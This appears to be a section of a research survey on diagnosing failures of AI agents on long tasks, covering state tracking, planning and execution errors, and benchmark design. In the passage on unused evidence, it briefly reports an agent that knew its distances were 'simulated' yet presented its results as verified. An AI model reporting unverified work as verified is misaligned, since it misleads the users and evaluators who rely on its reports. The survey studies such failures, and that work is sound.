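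They then used a simple task in which models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. The right answer for one letter doesn't depend on the others, so an earlier error can't make a later one unavoidable. The researchers corrupted correct letters or fixed wrong ones in a model's answer, then had the model write a later letter again.

Corrupting earlier letters made the next letter less likely to be correct, and fixing them made it more likely to be correct, but by a smaller amount. The share of errors in the whole answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Length had a separate effect, almost all of it within the first 67 letters. Each comparison used the same sequence and position, so a hard task or a damaged state can't explain the effect of the edits. The test involved no tools or feedback, so the effect could be larger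 or smaller in agents.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) used edited histories to study repeated tool calls in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models became more likely to make a call after seeing it fail. When the choice was limited to four possible calls, the chance of choosing the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked, but left the failed call in the history. Most of the effect remained. Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text, which the model tends to copy. Adding "do not repeat" to the prompt didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

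Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition. The deletion returned the model to the situation in which it had made the bad call, and it often made the same call again. Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry, but this may help only if something else changes, such as the random sampling of the model's output. Larger models may be better at using error messages, so Gumaan's percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

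Another approach is to divide the work so that each step receives little of what came before. *LEAD* (2026) found that isolating steps this way improved reliability more than just shortening the context. LEAD still lets the model look a few steps ahead and compares overlapping attempts, because a completely isolated step lacks the information to correct an earlier mistake.

### Injected context and a planted wrong count

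*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested whether text added to help an agent could cause errors. Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate. The model's answers stayed in its history.

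Serval scored each part of the answer separately. An earlier version of the scoring gave each line only one error label, so a wrong count could hide a wrong sum on the same line. Serval then measured the *hazard*, the chance of an error at a given step among runs that had not yet made that type of error. This keeps repeated errors from inflating the rate.

Without added text, the model never lost count in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps. Its hazard for errors about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase came from the design, because codes could reappear after 150 or 300 steps only late in a run. The model also began reporting new codes as duplicates. Earlier errors were probably not the whole cause, since the hazard still rose when Serval considered only steps with no errors of any kind before them. This is weak evidence, because the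 check included only five late errors.

Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record. The model lost count in all 20 runs, but its error rate for codes and sums hardly changed. Inserting a list of the codes seen so far reduced errors about duplicates, but the model again lost count in every run. A test that scored only duplicates would have made the list look like a clear improvement.

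In another experiment, Serval planted an error by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When each new record came with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

This is closer to a damaged state than to the self-conditioning it resembles, because the model kept correctly adding 1 to a wrong number. The scoring that Sinha and colleagues used would count only the planted answer as an error, whereas a comparison with the true count would mark every later line wrong. An evaluator who used the second method could report a very high chance of one error following another, even though the model had made no new mistakes.

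The reminder also worked when irrelevant text came before every record. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none with one. With neutral text of the same length in place of the reminder, it lost count in 19 runs. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. The model returned to the correct count for at least five steps in 8 of the 15 runs that included one, but later lost it again in 4 of those 8. Serval's program always had the correct count. A real agent would need a reliable source for it, such as a counter kept by the scaffold.

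## Testing whether the model has lost track of the state of the world

Serval could detect that Qwen3-8B had lost count because the model had to write down the count at every step. Agents in puzzles, terminals and browsers usually don't keep such a record, so evaluators have to look for actions that suggest an agent has lost track of the state, most obviously illegal ones.

### What an illegal action suggests

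An action that is illegal now but would have been legal several steps ago suggests a *stale state*, meaning that the agent's picture of the world is out of date. An action that was never legal during the run suggests that the agent misread the rules or the board.

Both kinds appear in this run, which takes place in the same walled Sokoban room, four squares wide and two deep. Coordinates give the column first, then the row. The player starts at (3,1), with the box just to the west at (2,1).

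| Attempt | Move | Player's square afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | east | (4,1) |
| 2 | south (blocked) | (4,1) |
| 3 | north | (4,2) |
| 4 | west | (3,2) |
| 5 | west | (2,2) |
| 6 | west | (1,2) |
| 7 | west (blocked) | (1,2) |

At attempt 2, the agent tried to move the player south into a wall. The player had been in the bottom row from the start, so this move would have been illegal in every earlier state too, and the agent may have thought the room had another row. At attempt 7, the agent tried to move the player west when it was already against the west wall. That move had been legal one step earlier, so the agent may have lost count of its moves and thought the player was farther east than it was.

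This is weak evidence. Moving west had been legal in every earlier state of the run, so any blocked move west would have looked stale, even if the agent knew its position but thought the room had a fifth column. The comparison is more useful for specific actions. If an agent tries to load a package in Lyon three steps after the package left, an outdated picture of the world is a much more likely explanation.

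An agent can also wrongly assume that its action changed the world. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent whose command fails for lack of permission. The agent misses the error and issues further commands that depend on the failed one. These later commands were never possible, but the agent's mistake is about the state, not the rules.

### Stale states outside games

In *STT-Arena* (2026), the environment changes while the agent works, for example when a route becomes blocked. Acting on the old state was a dominant type of failure. Agents kept to the plan they made before the change and repeated similar tool calls without checking what had happened.

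Some actions based on outdated information produce no error message. If someone changes the structure of a database, an agent that relies on the old structure may write a query that the database rejects, or one that runs and returns the wrong data. A count of rejected actions would include only the first kind of query.

An agent's outdated view of the world can also go unnoticed because the task succeeds. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, agents received 106 rejections for trying to repeat completed operations. These attempts affected 69 targets, of which 40 still counted as successes. In one run, an agent carried out an operation on day 6 and received confirmation on day 7, then tried to use the same authorisation again on days 7, 9 and 13. Gemini accounted for 59 of the 69 affected targets, so the total is little evidence of how common the problem is in other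 models.

### GridProbe's four tests

A model that makes an illegal move may have misread the board, misapplied a rule or lost track of earlier moves. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, built a benchmark called GridProbe to separate these causes. It has four short tests, or *probes*, based on Sokoban boards:

- *Recognition*: name the object in a marked square.
- *Localization*: give the row and column of a marked square.
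- *Single-step prediction*: given one move, say where the player starts and ends, and whether the move is a walk, a push or one of three kinds of blocked move.
- *State tracking*: given 5 to 20 moves, report the player's position after each one.

The main task is to solve 225 levels. The model either writes out a whole plan or plays interactively, choosing up to three moves before it sees the new board.

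Every board comes both as an image and as a grid of text characters. The rest of the prompt is nearly identical, so the difference between the two scores shows how much accuracy the model loses by reading the board from an image. This comparison is less reliable for the recognition probe, because its text version marks the square in question on a second grid, which the model has to line up with the first. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct named the right object in 27.5% of these text items, against 62.1% with images. When the researchers marked the square inside the board, the model's text score rose to 85.8%.

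A program replays each plan, and after every push a solver checks whether the level can still be solved. This shows how a model fails as well as how often. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking planned from images, it never moved a box in 85 of the 225 levels. With text, that fell to 30 levels, but the number of plans ending in a dead end rose from 46 to 82. The model could find the boxes but often pushed them to the wrong place.

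For state tracking, Zhang and colleagues also count *new errors*. If p̂_t is the position that the model reports after move a_t, the step contains a new error when

p̂_t ≠ γ(p̂_{t−1}, a_t),

that is, when the answer doesn't follow from the model's own previous answer. Suppose a player at (2,2) moves east, east and north across open floor, reaching (3,2), (4,2) and (4,3). A model that wrongly treats the first move as blocked might report (2,2), (3,2) and (3,3). All three positions are wrong, but only the first is a new error. Sinha and colleagues scored their running totals in much the same way.

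### The three diagnoses

Zhang and colleagues assign each model one main weakness, checking for them in this order:

- *Rule application*: the model does not score significantly above 40% on single-step prediction from text. Three of the five possible outcomes are blocked moves, so a model that never predicts one can score at most 40%.
- *Visual perception*: the model can apply the rules from text, but it does significantly worse with images, both in recognition or localization and in the interactive main task.
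- *Multi-step planning*: neither description fits, but the model still fails some levels from text.

The table shows four of the seven models they tested. The first percentage in each cell is for images and the second for text.

| | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 89.7 / 99.2 | 97.0 / 100 | 23.3 / 83.3 | 11.2 / 24.6 |
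| Single-step prediction | 99.4 / 98.2 | 100 / 100 | 50.0 / 81.0 | 20.7 / 22.0 |
| State tracking | 87.9 / 86.7 | 100 / 99.2 | 43.1 / 60.4 | 0.8 / 2.5 |
| Levels solved interactively | 81.3 / 85.3 | 87.1 / 84.0 | 5.8 / 32.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Main weakness | planning | planning | perception | rules |

Rule application was also the main weakness of the other three models, all open-source. But three of the four models in this group could apply the rules when the researchers described the two squares ahead of the player in words, predicting 89–98% of outcomes correctly. Their difficulty was finding those squares on the board. More than a third of the moves in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's plans ran into a wall or a box that couldn't move. An evaluator who saw only the plans might well have concluded that the model had lost track of the game.

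Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's main problem was counting rows and columns. Printing coordinates along the edge of the image raised its localization score from 23.3% to 75.4%. When the model played interactively from images, the coordinates also raised the share of levels it solved from 5.8% to 18.7%.

Losing track of the board explains little about why the two strongest models failed. In interactive play they saw the board again after at most three moves, so they had little to remember. They still failed 140 episodes across images and text, and 131 of these ended in a dead end. The evidence is clearer for Gemini, which tracked the player almost perfectly over as many as 20 moves but still pushed a box into a dead end in 60 of its 65 failures. GPT-6.1 reported the wrong final position in about one in eight tracking items, so tracking errors within a turn may have caused some of its pushes into dead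 ends.

The planning diagnosis depends on ruling out the other two, but the probes don't fully rule them out. The tracking probe tests only whether the model knows the player's position, not the positions of the boxes. The two models were also tested on the single-step and tracking probes only with the smaller boards, while a third of the main levels were larger.

### Training the weak ability

If a diagnosis is right, training the weak ability should also improve the abilities that depend on it. Zhang and colleagues trained only the image-processing parts of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, using 20,000 questions about the contents and positions of squares. The questions included no moves, rules or plans.

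| Score with images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | 23.3% | 90.8% |
| Single-step prediction | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| State tracking | 43.1% | 67.9% |
| Sokoban levels solved interactively | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| Mazes solved from a single written plan | 13.8% | 67.1% |

The tracking score rose by about 25 points even though the model had not practiced tracking, which means that many of its apparent tracking errors had come from misreading the board. At the first move, when the model has nothing to remember, the rate of new errors fell from 11.2% to 1.1%. About 155 of 225 interactive Sokoban episodes still ended in a dead end, almost the same number as before.

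The same questions didn't help Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, whose weakness was applying the rules. Its localization score rose to 100%, but its single-step score stayed at 20.7%. Further training on single moves raised that score to 84.3%, yet the model still tracked only 1.5% of sequences correctly and solved no levels.

Training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on complete solutions to 8,000 levels made it worse at solving levels interactively from text, and its success rate fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. It had learned to commit to more moves per turn, and more of its episodes ended in dead ends.

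These experiments are stronger evidence than the probe scores alone, because predictions based on a wrong diagnosis would probably have failed. But the experiments cover only small open models, and nobody has tested the planning diagnosis of GPT-6.1 and Gemini this way.

### Rebuilding a chessboard from the moves

Chess is a good test of state tracking because the moves determine the position exactly and a researcher can withhold the board. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 real games, each cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked it to write out the resulting position.

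Harang and colleagues marked the answers by comparing the moves allowed on the model's board with those allowed on the true one. Their measure estimates how often four random moves in a row that are legal on the model's board are also legal on the true board. Counting correct squares would be misleading, because a board that is missing only a king has 63 of 64 squares right but isn't a possible chess position. The average score on their measure fell from about 60% for the shortest games to 1.5% for the longest.

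A model that writes a wrong board may still have kept track of the state and made a notation mistake, or it might have written the correct board if prompted differently. A correct board is much stronger evidence about tracking, since a model is very unlikely to write one by luck.

Newer systems can sometimes keep track of a whole game. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) presents four games that the system Fugu played to checkmate while receiving only its opponents' moves. The developer chose these games as examples, so they don't show how often Fugu can do this.

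The choice of games also affects the result. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained small models on 10 million human games to give the complete position after every move. Their largest models got at least 99.95% of positions exactly right on new human games, and between 96.6% and 99.0% on games of random legal moves of the same length. On random games left at their original, longer lengths, the best model got about 80%. The rules are the same in all these games, so the models had probably relied partly on positions that are common in human play.

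### Why legal moves don't prove a sound model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal moves are poor evidence of an accurate internal picture. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

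A better test checks several moves at once. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation should be allowed after one sequence but not the other, although this difference may appear only many moves later. Vafa and colleagues developed a score for each requirement.

Researchers trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan, written as lists of directions. One model found the true shortest route in 97% of new cases, and nearly all its turns were legal. But it scored 0.10 out of 1 for recognising that two routes had reached the same state. When the researchers forced a random detour at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% of turns it fell to 8%. The model had learned to produce good routes without learning a consistent map. Another model, trained on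 random walks through the streets, still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for legal chess games that would make a model break the rules. They call a model *sound* if it gives a legal move after every legal sequence, so one counterexample shows that it isn't. They trained 24 small models on lists of moves. Those trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

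The models then played against an opponent that tried to provoke illegal moves. At each turn, it chose the legal move after which the model assigned the highest probability to some illegal reply. Every model eventually made illegal moves. The next table gives the results for one model trained in the usual way on 16 million human games.

| Opening | Illegal move against a random opponent | Illegal move against the searching opponent |
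|---|---|---|
| From the training games | 11% of games | about 39% of games |
| 10 random moves per player | 24% | 67% |
| 30 random moves per player | 50% | 86% |

Even if each of the model's moves had a 99.9% chance of being legal, about 7% of games in which it made 70 moves would contain an illegal one. The searching opponent caused far more illegal moves, and the rate rose as the positions became less familiar. Game length may explain part of this, because many of the models failed after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

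All these models learned only from routes or chess moves. The results show that a high rate of legal moves isn't proof of a sound internal model, but they don't show that today's leading language models lack one.

### Illegal moves don't prove a lost board either

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) reports that language models made invalid moves about 10% of the time and played worse as games went on. It interprets this as a sign that the models were losing track of the board. That may be right, but illegal moves can have other causes. In *ChessArena*, for example, models made illegal moves even when the prompt listed the legal ones.

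Balogh and Jelasity found that a model can also choose an illegal move when its internal activations contain enough information to rule it out. They trained a simple classifier to read the board from each model's activations. In one experiment, the opponent tried to make the classifier's board as inaccurate as possible. When the models trained on the largest collections then made an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the classifier's board in more than 80% of cases. They conclude that the board information had little influence on most of the models' moves.

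Long games cause other problems that can look like a loss of state. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) tested a model on a chess variant with a hidden piece. The model's rate of illegal attempts rose from 1.2% in its first 25 moves to 20.0% after its 50th, though the 20.0% comes from a small sample. The share of its answers that followed the required format also fell, from 85.6% in the first 25 moves to 47.8% in the next 25. In ordinary chess, that share fell from 85.8% to 65.7%, so about half the decline appeared even without a hidden piece to track. This comparison covers badly formed answers, not illegal moves.

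### Confirming a tracking failure

To test whether an illegal action happened because the model lost track of the state, an evaluator can return to the step before the action and make three copies of the run. The evaluator asks the model to describe the current state in the first copy, shows it the true state in the second, and leaves the third unchanged. The copies should be separate because writing out the state may itself help the model act correctly. The evaluator should continue each copy several times, since the model may avoid the error by chance.

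| | The error disappears when the model sees the state | The error remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes the state wrongly | probably a tracking failure | a tracking failure with a second cause, or the model ignores the state |
| The model describes the state correctly | the model had the information but didn't use it | probably a problem with rules, planning or format |

In *SIMMER* (2026), helping GPT-5.4 keep track of which preconditions held reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan. Latent failures, which come from hidden hazards, stayed about the same, at 1.11 per plan without help and 1.13 with it. Poor tracking therefore seems to explain most of the immediate failures but not the latent ones.

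*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) found a similar split in chess commentary. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 usually described the current board correctly, but the continuations they suggested became inconsistent after several moves. Giving the models tools to look up the board and check moves removed most of the basic errors. The remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as overlooking a defence.

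A test of whether the model has lost track of the state should give it the current state and no other help. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that performance fell by almost 30% for Grok 3 Mini and almost 10% for o4-mini when the models could no longer look up their legal moves. This doesn't show that they had lost track of the board, because with a list of legal moves they also don't have to apply the rules themselves. GridProbe's interactive format has a similar problem. Seeing the board every few moves raised GPT-6.1's success with images by 19.5 percentage points and Gemini's by 4.9. GPT-6.1's larger gain fits its weaker tracking, but each new turn also gave the models another chance to plan.

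*LUMINA* (2026) separates these kinds of help by supplying the true state, the plan, or both. When it supplies the state, it can also remove the earlier history to test whether the length of the record hurts performance. Removing the history without supplying the state would make tracking impossible, so the design has six combinations instead of eight. An evaluator can also add neutral text of the same length as the state, as Serval did, to check that the reminder helps because of its content.

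If an error remains after the model has seen the true state, the model may not have used that information. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI annotator to examine failed runs, and in 68 of them it found early evidence against the agent's mistaken belief. The agent acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41 it never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 it acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. One agent noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it had found as verified. An evaluator should check that the model's next decision takes the new information into account.

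*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this use of information separately. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user lives in Lyon, and the user later mentions a new flat in Lille. One question tests whether the assistant realises the old address is out of date. Another is worded as if the user still lives in Lyon, to test whether the assistant objects. A third is a request for something like a restaurant recommendation, to test whether the assistant uses the new city without a reminder. An evaluator who asked only the first question could miss a failure on the other two.

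*STOCKTAKE* (2026) has models manage supplies in a simulation. A conventional program receives the same observations as the model and estimates the hidden conditions from them. Comparing the two showed that leading models failed mainly at choosing actions, not at estimating those conditions. The program had an advantage because it used the simulation's exact probabilities. The researchers also relied on the models' written explanations to judge what they had noticed, so a model that tracked something without mentioning it would have appeared to miss it.

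## Separating a bad plan from the bad execution of a good one

An agent that knows the exact state of the world can still fail, either because its plan is bad or because it carries out a good plan badly. These failures need different remedies, since better planning won't help an agent that doesn't follow its plans, but both can produce the same actions in the log.

### Slips and mistakes

The distinction comes from the study of human error. The psychologist James Reason defined an error as a planned series of actions that misses its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes his 1990 definitions. *Slips* and *lapses* are failures in carrying out or remembering a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was adequate. *Mistakes* are failures of judgement in choosing a goal or the means to reach it, whether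 or not the actions then go to plan. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* gives skipping a step through inattention as an example of a slip, and applying a plan that doesn't suit the situation as an example of a mistake.

This sense of "mistake" is narrower than the everyday one. In the delivery task, if the agent writes down the correct five-action plan but then drives to Lille instead of Lyon, it has made a slip. If it had planned to visit Lille first and collect the package afterwards, the same drive would be a mistake. The two errors look identical in the action log.

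Reason thought mistakes were much harder to detect than slips. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he points out that the ideal plan isn't always obvious, so people may disagree about whether there was a mistake. Evaluators of agents have the same difficulty. A program can flag an illegal move from the rules alone, but recognising a legal move that belongs to a bad plan requires a solver or a judge.

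### What each looks like in a log

Four patterns often raise the question of whether the plan or its execution was at fault, and each has both kinds of explanation.

| Pattern | If the plan was bad | If the execution was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves that don't help | The plan serves the wrong goal, or there is no plan | The agent picks moves that its plan doesn't contain |
| A move that helps now and traps the agent later | The agent didn't look far enough ahead | The agent meant to stop one square earlier |
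| A correct plan abandoned midway | The agent wrongly decided that the plan wouldn't work | The agent lost its place in the plan |
| A loop | The agent has no alternative to the approach that failed | The agent forgot that it had already tried this |

In Sokoban, a losing move can look like progress. Suppose a storage square lies at the bend of a narrow L-shaped corridor, and a second box lies beyond the bend. If the player pushes the first box onto the square, the player can no longer move it or get past it to the second box, so the game is lost. An evaluator who counted the boxes in place would record that move as an improvement. The two strongest models in GridProbe, whose main weakness was planning, failed mostly by pushing boxes into dead ends.

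If the agent wrote out a plan, reading it helps to tell bad planning from bad execution. A stronger test is to replace either the plan or the execution. An evaluator can give the agent a plan known to be good, so that any remaining failures come from execution, or have a reliable program carry out the agent's own plan exactly, so that any failures come from the plan.

Web agents do badly on the first test. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents received plans written by people but completed only 38.5% of them, and they succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. The two rates are close, so the plans seem to have been sound. The agents had trouble turning a subgoal into the right clicks and typing. In their test of running totals, Sinha and colleagues also found that errors accumulated when they supplied the plan.

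*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) comes closer to the second test. The agent first declares what kind of plan it will use, such as a fixed sequence or a search, and software designed for that kind of plan then guides its execution. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, this agent succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 48% for an agent that wrote a plan and then acted in the usual step-by-step way. On real software repairs, the gain was smaller, from 36% to 44%. Poor execution apparently caused many of the household failures, while most of the software failures had some other cause or needed a different kind of help.

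Even a clear execution failure may have begun with a bad plan. Planning errors made up about a quarter of the root errors that Rahman and colleagues found, and other errors followed from them.

### MindTopo's categories

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MindTopo*, tested models on visual puzzles about connection, order, enclosure and knots. Some tasks ask a question about a picture. In others, which the researchers call planning tasks, the model plays a puzzle move by move. They sampled 35 failures by each of two models on each task, 910 in all, and sorted them into seven categories:

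- *Instruction following*: the response is unusable, for example because it breaks off before giving an answer.
- *Task understanding*: the model has the wrong idea of the task or its rules.
- *Perception grounding*: the model misreads the picture.
- *Feature-state prediction*: the model wrongly predicts the state of the scene.
- *Topological invariance*: the model is wrong about a property that bending and stretching can't change, such as whether a loop is knotted.
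- *Dynamic violation*: the model attempts a change that the rules don't allow.
- *Action planning*: the model chooses its actions badly.

The researchers assigned each failure to only one category, the earliest stage that went wrong. If a model misread the board and also planned badly, they counted only the misreading, so the figures may understate how common bad planning was.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the move-by-move puzzles, it usually made legal moves but chose them badly. Action planning was its largest failure category, at 41.1%, while dynamic violations, in which a model breaks the rules, accounted for just 0.6%. Dynamic violations were the largest category for the open model InternVL3.5-241B, at 29.1%.

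These averages depend heavily on the choice of puzzles. In Chat Noir, where the player places blocks on a grid to trap a moving cat, 34 of Gemini's 35 sampled failures were action-planning errors. Those 34 are nearly half of its action-planning errors across the five puzzles. All of InternVL's dynamic violations came from Chat Noir and a puzzle in which the player draws a single path that separates coloured squares.

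A third puzzle, Swap, shows why legal moves can be useless. The player rearranges coloured blocks by moving one at a time into an empty slot. Any block may move there, but on the easier boards both models moved only the blocks next to the slot, as if in an ordinary sliding puzzle. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 67.1% of the failures in Swap. In Reason's terms, these failures were mistakes, because the models followed a plan for a different game.

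All 13 models that Ge and colleagues tested scored higher on the picture questions than on the move-by-move puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, averaged 59.5% on the questions and 49.8% on the puzzles. The gap is weak evidence that models find planning especially difficult, because the two sets use different scenes and a puzzle requires many correct decisions instead of one. On the easier half of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra did better on the puzzles, scoring 81.9% on them and 76.3% on the questions.

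### Loops in an empty corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the storage square at the other, and a single box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The models had to write out the whole sequence of moves, and one move too many or too few counted as a failure.

DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b became much less accurate when the solution needed more than about 25 moves. In long corridors they often repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they reached the output limit. Monti and colleagues compare this to a search that keeps no record of where it has been.

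There was hardly anything to search, however, and the correct answer was one move repeated many times. A model that fails to stop in time will produce something that looks like a loop. Monti and colleagues suspect that counting errors are the main cause. Even a small chance of miscounting at each square would add up over a long corridor. Miscounting doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at a length of 50, though it may have memorised similar examples.

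The second experiment gives better evidence for miscounting. GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL, the planning notation, and a conventional planner then worked out the moves. The planner could not make planning errors, but many of the answers were still wrong, often because the player didn't travel far enough. Only 7 of 320 runs had errors in the notation itself. In most of the other failures, the model had described the wrong corridor, and the planner had solved it correctly.

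The corridors test counting and keeping one's place more than choosing between alternatives, so the original abstract goes too far in suggesting a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". Monti and colleagues also acknowledge that results from corridors may not carry over to richer planning problems.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument over how to interpret such failures began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

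The models had to write out every move, and a simulator replayed the list and recorded the first wrong one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and around move 100 with ten. Giving the models a complete algorithm for the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general reasoning ability and might be running into "fundamental barriers".

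In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the long lists of moves were the problem. Each move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a solution with about 12 disks. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. In a revised reply, Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit and argues instead that they chose to stop early. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

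Stopping early may explain some failures, but a shortened list of moves need not contain a wrong one. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves long before the end, and the evidence supports them on this point. They have since dropped towers of more than 12 disks from the experiment.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, so output length can't be the main explanation. Occasional slips could still be the cause, because one bad move at any stage made the whole attempt fail.

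Lawsen also points out that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would write 10,000 tokens without an error only about 37% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues answer that DeepSeek-R1 still failed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, and did so slightly sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but a model can also make slips that don't depend on chance.

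Slips at a constant rate don't fit the results either. A model that got 2% of its moves wrong would make its first error around move 50 on average, but would solve a five-disk tower only 53% of the time, whereas Claude almost always solved it. Errors must have become more frequent with taller towers or later in the sequence.

Claude also got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disk tower, so a model following one reliable procedure would have got equally far in both. Claude evidently didn't apply the procedure consistently.

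When Lawsen asked several of the models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they almost always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. The program appears in many textbooks, so this shows that the models could recall the plan, not that they could carry it out move by move. They also did no better when given the algorithm. Together, these results suggest that the models had a good plan for the puzzle and executed it badly.

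Shojaee and colleagues obtained a similar result with a supplied algorithm for another puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places. That algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the models still had to search for the solution, although the researchers describe them as only having to execute the prescribed steps. This result is therefore much weaker evidence of bad execution.

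### The impossible river crossings

In the second disputed puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues scored the models as failing on cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, although those cases have no solution.

This criticism was correct, and they have removed those cases. They maintain that their conclusion stands because the models already failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. The first wrong move came as early as the fourth. The models they tested did fail, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of the same size.

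Gemini also reliably solved crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are long but easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings and never puts an actor at risk. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle needs.

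### Language models against conventional planners

The models in the Hanoi dispute are now old, as are most of the studies behind the claim that language models can't plan. Corrêa and colleagues tested several generations of models on 360 new tasks based on an international planning competition. They also scrambled the tasks by replacing every meaningful name with a random string, which removes clues such as "drive" or "truck" but makes no difference to a conventional planner.

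| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |

The claim was reasonable for GPT-3.5 but is false for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also tested on much harder tasks. In PlanBench, a common earlier test, the block-stacking tasks had at most five blocks and took up to 16 steps. The new ones had up to 477 blocks, and some plans took more than 1,000 steps. Block stacking was also one of the four puzzles on which Shojaee and colleagues saw models' accuracy collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 new tasks, five more than the best planner.

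The scores on scrambled tasks show that the models still get some help from familiar words, though the newest rely on them least. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a scrambled puzzle from its structure, for instance identifying Sokoban from the way objects moved on a grid. It did this in four of the eight domains. Its score fell by seven tasks in total across those four and by the same number across the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

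Conventional planners still have some advantages. They run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Planners are also clearly better at finding the shortest plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved. The scores don't show whether its plans for those tasks were badly conceived or were good plans with a slip, since a single illegal action makes a plan of hundreds of steps fail.

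### Whole plans and next steps

The *Agent Planning Benchmark* covers everyday agent work, such as using software tools to answer a request. The model being tested writes a complete plan in 1,109 of the cases. In another 900, it is given the record of a partly finished task and chooses the next one to three actions. A language model judges whether each answer is correct.

| Model | Whole plans correct | Next actions correct |
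|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
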